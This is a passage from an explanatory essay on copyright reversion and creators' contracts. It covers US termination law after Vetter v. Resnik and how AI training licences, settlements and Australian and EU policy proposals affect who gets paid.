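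Article 22 of the EU's 2019 directive is broader but weaker. It requires member states to let authors and performers reclaim rights for lack of exploitation, but a rightsholder can apparently keep all the rights by using any one of them. A publisher could keep unused audiobook rights by selling a few paperbacks. Yuvaraj and Giblin suspect lawmakers chose such a strict test because one rule had to satisfy every industry. The directive also prevents contracts from overriding the right to information about earnings, but doesn't give the right to reclaim the same protection.

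The UK's "terms of trade" limit what the buyer can take in the first place. Since 2004, public broadcasters such as the BBC have had to follow regulator-approved codes when they commission programmes from independent producers. The producers keep control of secondary rights, such as foreign sales, and share the proceeds with the broadcaster. International income from UK television rights grew by an average of 22% a year from 2004 to 2008, and by around 7% a year after that. Yuvaraj and Giblin consider this the most effective of the British reforms they studied. The reform is evidence that investment can survive shorter, narrower transfers, but foreign demand for television may have been growing anyway. The producers are also companies, so a screenwriter who has assigned all rights to one may see little of the extra money.

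### Designing the right

From these successes and failures, Yuvaraj and Giblin derive eight principles for lawmakers:

1. Leave investors enough time to justify making the work.
2. Set different rules for different industries, since news articles lose their value much faster than recordings.
3. Choose triggers that free unused formats and languages even when the rightsholder is using others.
4. Update the rules as technology and business practices change.
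5. Make the rules clear enough that both sides know when rights return.
6. Stop contracts from defeating the right.
7. Make careful exceptions for employees' work, adaptations and collective works such as encyclopedias.
8. Make the right cheap to enforce and protect creators from retaliation.

Some of these principles conflict. An inalienable 20-year limit could discourage a publisher from paying for a new edition in year 18, which would breach the first principle. Yuvaraj and Giblin would let the two sides replace the old contract with a new one that restarts the 20 years. A powerful publisher could abuse that, for example by refusing to buy an author's next book unless the author signs a new contract for the old one. In a similar US case, John Steinbeck's widow made a new agreement with his publisher in 1994, and a court later held that it had replaced his 1938 contract, which left his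 children with nothing to terminate. A minimum wait before the two sides could restart the 20 years would help.

Adaptations create a different problem. Andrzej Sapkowski's *Witcher* books have led to a film, two television adaptations, comics and a very successful video game. If Sapkowski could withdraw the underlying rights from all of them, he could threaten to shut them down unless he received an unreasonable share of the revenue. US law avoids this by letting existing adaptations continue on the old terms after termination, however unfair those terms are. Yuvaraj and Giblin suggest letting the adaptations continue but giving the original creator a right to fair payment. That seems better than either extreme, although a court or tribunal would have to decide what was fair.

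Rightsholders have long used contracts to defeat reversion. Under an earlier US law, copyright lasted 28 years and the author could renew it for another 28. One of the lyricists of "When Irish Eyes Are Smiling", who needed money, sold his renewal rights in that song and 69 others for $1,600. In 1943 the Supreme Court held that authors could sell these rights in advance, which largely defeated the purpose of the rights. In Spain, where publishing contracts can last only 15 years, publishers have allegedly added clauses that renew the contracts automatically.

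Fear of retaliation is harder to remove by law, because a publisher can decline an author's next book without giving a reason. Yuvaraj and Giblin suggest letting unions enforce the reversion right for a whole group, or making reversion automatic so no individual has to ask for it.

### Does US termination reach abroad?

A contract can also defeat reversion if it is governed by another country's law. Duran Duran assigned the worldwide copyright in their songs to a music publisher in 1980, under a contract governed by English law. When band members later tried to use their right under US law to end the assignment of the US copyrights, the publisher sued in London. The High Court ruled in 2016, "not without hesitation", that this breached the contract. The band got permission to appeal, but the case settled.

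That ruling may not settle the question, because neither side had disputed that English law applied. In 2019 a US appeals court let the Italian composer Ennio Morricone terminate US rights under a contract governed by Italian law. Richard Arnold, the English judge in the Duran Duran case, later wrote an article with Jane Ginsburg, who had been an advocate in the Morricone case. Yuvaraj and Giblin report that Arnold and Ginsburg argued that a creator's assignment of a US copyright is always subject to the termination right, whatever law governs the contract.

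*Vetter v. Resnik* raised the question of whether US termination also returns rights in other countries. Cyril Vetter and Donald Smith wrote "Double Shot (Of My Baby's Love)" in 1962 and transferred the worldwide rights a year later for one dollar. Vetter gave notice in 2019 under the rules for pre-1978 transfers, and the termination took effect in 2022. Leading commentators had long assumed that only US rights come back. Courts had taken the same view, including in a 2008 ruling in the Superman litigation, according to JD Supra's *Copyright Termination Without Borders*.

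On 12 January 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Vetter had recovered his rights worldwide, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's summary, *Vetter v. Resnik* (2026). The Authors Guild, which supported Vetter, says this applies as long as the copyright arose under US law. The court reasoned that returning only the US rights would give Vetter less than he had transferred.

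Music companies asked the Supreme Court to overturn the decision, warning of "chaos", according to Music Business Worldwide's *The majors and BMG asked the US Supreme Court*. Twenty intellectual property professors backed their petition in a brief filed by Ochoa (2026). But on 19 October 2026 the court affirmed the ruling without considering it, because four justices had stepped aside, leaving too few to hear the case (US Supreme Court, *Docket for 25-1391*, 2026). Hicks (2026), in *Supreme Court Can’t Take up Copyright Case*, notes that all four have book deals with Penguin Random House, whose parent company also owns BMG, one of the petitioners.

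Vetter keeps his worldwide rights, but the Supreme Court's order doesn't decide the question for anyone else. The Fifth Circuit's decision binds only federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, so courts elsewhere in the US and abroad can still disagree. A songwriter with an English-law contract could win worldwide rights in Louisiana and then be sued for breach of contract in London.

### A reversion system that raises money

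*Copyright Reversion* ends with a much more radical proposal, drawn from Giblin's 2018 article *A New Copyright Bargain?* Rights in most works, including books, music and visual art, would return to their creators automatically after about 25 years. Creators who wanted to keep their rights would register as that date approached, and could then make a new deal with the old publisher or a different one. If they didn't register, a public "cultural steward" would hold the rights on trust.

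The steward would make unclaimed works widely available and charge for some uses. It might license old books in bulk to universities and libraries, or forgotten songs to musicians who want to reuse them. The income would pay for grants, fellowships, prizes and pensions for creators. Giblin takes the idea partly from Victor Hugo, who wanted publishers of out-of-copyright books to support new writers. Creators who had failed to register could still reclaim their rights later.

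The steward is meant to fix a weakness of automatic reversion. In Canada, rights return to an author's heirs 25 years after the author's death, but many heirs don't know this, and publishers often carry on as before. Under Giblin's proposal, someone would always be responsible for the work. International treaties restrict registration requirements for copyright, but Giblin argues that a carefully designed system could comply.

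The steward might not raise much money. Creators and heirs would register the works they expected to earn something, leaving the steward mostly with works nobody thought worth claiming. Even Untapped's books, which experts had chosen, averaged 37 sales in their first year. The steward could license millions of works in bulk, so tiny amounts per work might add up. But the costs of keeping records, finding customers and dealing with creators who came back for their rights could absorb much of the income.

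## What do these remedies imply for AI training and licensing?

Giblin discusses AI mainly as another reason to care who holds the copyright. In *Copyright Reversion*, Yuvaraj and Giblin argue that record labels will license their catalogues to AI companies whenever that makes commercial sense, even against artists' interests. The labels hold broad rights for the full copyright term, so an unhappy artist can't take a recording elsewhere. The book's example is the major labels' negotiations with YouTube over a tool that would generate new music in the voices of existing artists.

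The book also treats AI as an opportunity for creators who get their rights back. Yuvaraj and Giblin point out that generative AI is making translations and other adaptations much cheaper, so leaving those rights unused now wastes more than it once did. Spain and Lithuania already let authors reclaim the rights for languages a publisher hasn't used. A novelist whose English edition still sells could take back the Italian rights and commission a machine translation, or take back the audiobook rights and use a synthetic narrator. Some of the novelist's gain would come at the expense of human translators and narrators, who are creators too.

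Giblin's Melbourne Law School staff profile, *Professor Rebecca Giblin*, describes her current research on whether AI creates a case for "rights to self", meaning rights based on what is due to people as humans, as distinct from machines or corporations. Such rights might protect a singer's voice even when a label owns every recording of it, though the profile doesn't give this example. Giblin and Doctorow also appeared on This Week in Tech's *Hurriquake!* (2023), which covered the threat to writers and the use of copyrighted work to train AI. None of this amounts to a position on whether AI companies should need permission to train, so any account of what Giblin's remedies imply for that dispute is partly an inference from arguments about other subjects.

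### Doctorow's lunch-money argument

Doctorow has applied the reasoning of *Chokepoint Capitalism* to AI training, and these conclusions are Doctorow's own. If lawmakers gave creators a new right to license AI training, Doctorow argues, publishers and labels would demand it in their next standard contract, as they do with other rights, and sell it to AI companies themselves. Doctorow compares this to giving a bullied child more lunch money, which only makes the bullies richer. Doctorow thinks creators instead need labour power, the ability to bargain together over how companies use AI at work. According to the podcast *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* (2026), by Rozenshtein, Klonick and colleagues, Doctorow's latest book similarly treats the investment bubble and the new working arrangements around AI as more important than what the technology can do.

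The 2023 Hollywood writers' strike is a good example because screenwriters generally don't own their scripts. Most are works made for hire, so a new training right would probably have gone straight to the studios. The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days and won a contract that stops studios from requiring writers to use AI. Studios must also tell writers when material they give them was generated by AI. AI text doesn't count as source material, so a studio can't generate a rough story and pay a writer the lower rate for adapting it.

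The contract didn't pay writers for training, however. The union only reserved the right to argue that training on its members' scripts was prohibited. The strike shows that organised workers can control how their employers use AI. But an outside AI company that has already copied the scripts doesn't need the writers to come back to work, so the strike isn't evidence that they can make it pay.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group that Doctorow advises, also opposes using copyright to restrict training. In *EFF to Courts* (2026), Noble and McSherry argue that using copyright to protect existing gatekeepers helps neither the public nor individual artists. But the EFF's main concern, unlike Doctorow's, is protecting fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission. It filed a brief defending fair use in the authors' and publishers' litigation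 against OpenAI in October 2026. In *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone* (2026), McSherry and Noble say the ruling will affect researchers, journalists, people with disabilities and many others who aren't represented in the case. Someone could accept that argument and still think authors would be better off with a right to charge for training.

### Who received the licensing money?

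Early deals allow a rough test of the lunch-money prediction. In 2024 HarperCollins asked some authors for permission to license their older nonfiction books to an AI company. It reportedly offered them $2,500 per title and kept the same amount. The following year the Australian publisher Black Inc asked its authors, at a few days' notice, to let it license their books for AI training and related uses in return for half the net proceeds.

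Authors received half the licence income, and publishers had to ask their permission, which counts against the strongest version of Doctorow's prediction. But the Authors Guild, which represents US writers, argues that authors should receive 75% to 85% of such income, because a publisher that passes on a finished book is acting more like an agent. On a $5,000 licence, that would be $3,750 to $4,250, so by the Guild's standard HarperCollins took $1,250 to $1,750 too much per title. Black Inc also gave its authors short notice, which looks more like a standard form than a negotiation.

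Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement is harder to fit to the prediction. It resolved claims that the company had downloaded pirated books, and a judge had already ruled that training itself was fair use, so the money isn't really a licence fee. It came to about $3,000 per book before legal fees. For most trade and university press books, the author and publisher split the payment evenly unless a claimant asked for something else. An author whose rights had reverted before Anthropic copied the book had no publisher to share with, which would roughly double the author's payment.

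The settlement is evidence that copyright can bring authors substantial money, at least when they act as a group. Lawyers negotiated it for the whole class, and a court had to approve it. An author negotiating alone to sell a new book to a publisher would have neither advantage.

Recorded music looks closer to what Yuvaraj and Giblin feared. The major labels' 2024 lawsuits against Suno and Udio, two companies that make AI song generators, feature prominently in *Labor not property*, a Verso Books essay that urges artists to fight as workers and not as property owners. The labels accused the companies of "wholesale theft" that threatened everyone music employs. In late 2025 Universal settled with Udio and Warner settled with both, and the labels agreed to license music for new AI services. The labels said that artists could choose whether to take part, which is better than the book's account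 suggests. They didn't publish the sums, so outsiders can't work out what share artists will get.

These deals are also a weak test of Doctorow's prediction because it concerns future contracts. HarperCollins and Black Inc asked permission for books whose contracts mostly predated AI licensing and, in the Guild's view, didn't give publishers the training rights. Publishers can now add a training clause to their standard contracts, and a first-time author will find it no easier to refuse than any other clause. Better evidence would be the share of new contracts that grant training rights and what authors get in return.

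### Copyright as something to bargain with

The Australian Society of Authors (2025) argues that creators still need copyright when AI companies use their work. Its submission to the Productivity Commission, the Australian government's economic advisory body, calls copyright the "pay packet" of the country's creators and argues that letting AI companies train without permission would destroy emerging licensing markets. The society doesn't rely on individual bargaining alone, and also wants a mandatory code of conduct for companies offering generative AI in Australia.

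The legal scholar Graeme Austin makes a similar case for New Zealand. Victoria University of Wellington's *AI companies want copyright exemptions* (2025) presents his view that a licensing market is creators' best protection. AI companies often copy protected work without paying and then generate substitutes for it. A novelist then loses both payment for the copying and sales to readers who choose the cheaper substitute.

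This is a good answer to Doctorow for published authors. Screenwriters could strike because studios needed their next script. A novelist can't withdraw a book that an AI company already has, and AI companies don't employ novelists. Without copyright, most authors would have no way to make those companies negotiate. Doctorow's argument is also much stronger against adding a right than against keeping one. If authors still hold the training rights in their older books, a law that allowed free training would take something valuable from them, even if publishers lost more.

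Requiring permission for AI training does less for a musician who has assigned every recording to a label, because the label decides whether to give it. ARIA, which represents Australian record labels, argues in its *Open letter* that creators should be free to refuse permission and should be paid if they grant it. For many recordings, though, the label would make that decision. It would also receive the payment first and then apply the artist's contract, which may include an old royalty rate and an unpaid debt.

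Giblin's framework is useful at this second stage, once someone has agreed to pay. A time limit on transfers would let a musician renegotiate after their label had started earning from AI. Disclosure of earnings would show what the label received, and a minimum share that no contract could remove would stop the label from keeping all of it. McNamara (2026) reports in *Urgent calls from creatives for AI protection under copyright* that an Australian union, the Media, Entertainment and Arts Alliance, wants something close to this last remedy. In May 2026 it began campaigning for an inalienable right to payment whenever a creator's work is publicised, extended to digital and AI uses. That would answer the lunch-money objection fairly directly, because companies couldn't use contracts to take the money from creators.

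The framework offers much less guidance on whether training should need permission at all. Its distinction between incentives and rewards might justify a share for creators, because AI companies are earning money from old works whose authors never expected that income. But the same distinction could support free training on works whose investors recouped their money long ago. Reversion also cannot undo training. If a songwriter reclaims a song in 2030, the AI company still has the model it trained on that song in 2026. The songwriter could refuse the next licence, but refusing may achieve little if the company no longer needs one.

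Drafters of use-it-or-lose-it rights would also have to decide whether licensing a book for AI training counts as exploiting it. A publisher might argue that it does, and so keep rights to a neglected novel that it would otherwise lose. That argument might succeed under Europe's rule, which apparently lets one use preserve every right. Yuvaraj and Giblin prefer separate triggers, which suggests that a training licence shouldn't preserve the print or translation rights.

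Rules for dividing licence fees don't address competition from AI output. If cheap AI-generated novels halve a writer's sales, a few thousand dollars for training won't make up the loss. Giblin and Yuvaraj already accept that creative markets have too many workers for the money available. AI adds to that oversupply, and its output can be sold at prices too low for a human creator to live on.

### Australia's changing proposals

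Australia has considered nearly every approach within about sixteen months. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission suggested a text and data mining exception, which would allow copying without permission for computer analysis, including some AI training. Creators and rightsholders would have received no payment for uses the exception covered. None of Giblin's remedies would have helped, because those uses would have produced no licence income to disclose or share.

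The government ruled out that exception in October. According to Mallesons' *Creators first*, it then turned to three priorities: whether to set up paid collective licensing or keep voluntary deals, how copyright applies to AI-generated material, and a possible small-claims forum for cheaper enforcement. The forum would help creators who couldn't afford to sue, but not if they had assigned their copyright.

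Officials consulted on two collective schemes. Under extended collective licensing, a collecting society can license works on behalf of rightsholders who aren't its members, though they can usually opt out. Under a compulsory statutory licence, rightsholders could not opt out. Screenrights (2025), a collecting society for film and television, supports the extended scheme because it would give AI companies efficient access to works and pay copyright holders. Its survey found that many members who were open to AI licensing felt they lacked the resources or ability to arrange it themselves.

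That is an advantage for small rightsholders, but a society that pays whoever owns the rights doesn't help creators who have assigned theirs. Capital Brief's *Productivity Commission calls for AI copyright delay* reports that intellectual property experts and the media union raised a similar objection, that the proposed schemes didn't adequately protect creators from imbalances of market power. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring the society to pay creators a set share directly. The Productivity Commission advised the government to wait three years before considering changes.

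In July 2026, AI companies were promoting a different scheme, under which they would get a permit to train on copyrighted works and pay into a public benefit fund. So (2026) reports in *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* that Anthropic was pushing to be able to train legally in Australia before its stock exchange listing. The Strategist's *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* argues that the scheme would give creators and rightsholders more than they are likely to get from direct negotiation, and that the government could adjust the permit or the fund as technology changed.

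This proposal may do better than ordinary licensing on Giblin's question of who gets the money, because a fund could pay musicians directly, even those who had assigned all their rights to a label. It somewhat resembles the public steward in Giblin's 2018 proposal, which would use income from unclaimed works for grants and pensions. But the steward would hold only rights that creators had left unclaimed after about 25 years, whereas a training permit would also cover new works whose creators wanted to refuse. The fund might also pay the wrong people. IMPF's *International and Australian Rightsholder Letter to Prime Minister* (2026), which opposes the scheme on behalf of rightsholders, describes it as allowing training on the world's works while compensating Australian creatives. Under that description, a Canadian songwriter would get nothing for work used in training.

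Prime Minister Anthony Albanese seemed to reject this kind of bargain in mid-July. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026) quotes his statement that no company should use Australian work for AI without the artist's control, including over its price, and that "Anything less, is theft". In *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay*, Morrow (2026) welcomed the national framework announced that month because it ruled out AI exemptions, but warned that much First Nations cultural knowledge falls outside copyright and remains unprotected.

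In July, Albanese promised artists control, but under copyright that control belongs to whoever holds the rights. If AI companies had to get a licence, they would pay the holder of the training rights, whether that was an author who had kept them or a label that had acquired them. The licence requirement wouldn't by itself give the label's artists a minimum share of the payment, access to the accounts or a date when their rights return. For creators who have signed away all their rights, Albanese's promise depends entirely on reforms of the kind Giblin proposes.

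By September the policy seemed to be moving again. Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) reported that the government was considering allowing training on local content. According to a protest letter from the News/Media Alliance (2026) and other rightsholders' groups, one reported option would protect AI companies from copyright claims if they paid into a fund or reached a set number of licensing deals. A quota of deals seems especially likely to favour rightsholders, because an AI company could meet it most cheaply by signing with a few publishers and labels that control large catalogues. These are the companies Giblin and Doctorow worry about.

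Any scheme that lets companies train without permission could also face a constitutional challenge. In *WTF now?! #59*, Bledsoe (2026) reports the constitutional scholar Anne Twomey's warning that, depending on the drafting, such a scheme could amount to an acquisition of property, for which Australia's constitution requires "just terms". Any court-ordered compensation would presumably go to the copyright owners, so a singer whose label owned the recordings might again have to rely on the contract for a share.

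Copyright Plus, a proposal that academics at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) published in October 2026, comes closest to Giblin's approach. UNSW's *Copyright Plus proposes a fairer deal for creators* (2026) presents it as a way to treat creators more fairly without trying to return to a time before AI. Kathy Bowrey, one of its authors, points out that the person who created or performed a work doesn't always hold its copyright, which the Albanese statement doesn't mention. Bledsoe summarises the model as a combination of transparency, fair pay, ways to opt out and enforcement.

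Giblin's list includes both transparency and fair pay, but requiring AI companies to list their sources would differ from requiring publishers to report income. Fair pay would help creators most if they couldn't sign away their right to it. The effect of an opt-out would depend on whether the performer or the label could use it. Reversion isn't among the four main elements, so a creator unhappy with a rightsholder's AI deals might be paid more fairly but still be unable to leave.

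The government had not released a draft law by early November. Rightsholders continued to campaign. The Point's *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026) describes a petition that the music rights body APRA launched with support from authors, news publishers and record labels. In December, Bansal's *AI is learning from creators' work* (2026) reported that a parliamentary committee had backed payment for creators whose work trains AI, and that a major law firm was exploring a class action. Neither the committee's support nor the possible class action yet settles whose permission would be needed or how creators and rightsholders would divide the money.

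### Disclosure of training data in Europe

The EU has gone further on transparency. Its AI Act of 2024 requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. In the European Commission's template, companies describe their main datasets and list the web domains they scraped most heavily, but they don't have to list every work. The Commission gained the power to enforce this in August 2026, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

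Such a summary mostly gives creators clues. A novelist might recognise a collection known to contain pirated books, or a journalist might find the website where all their articles appeared. Either could then look for stronger evidence, join a lawsuit or ask a publisher what it had licensed. European law also lets rightsholders opt out of much text and data mining, though the News/Media Alliance says opt-outs don't work in practice. A musician who had assigned the rights in a recording to a label could find the recording's likely source in the summary but would still depend on the label to object.

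Article 19 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive requires the publisher or label, not the AI company, to report earnings. If a publisher licensed a novel to an AI company for $5,000, the publisher's annual report to the author should include that income, but the AI company's public summary of its training data needn't mention the novel or the price. If the company scraped the novel from a pirate site instead, the publisher would have no income to report, and the author might learn of the use only from the AI company's summary.
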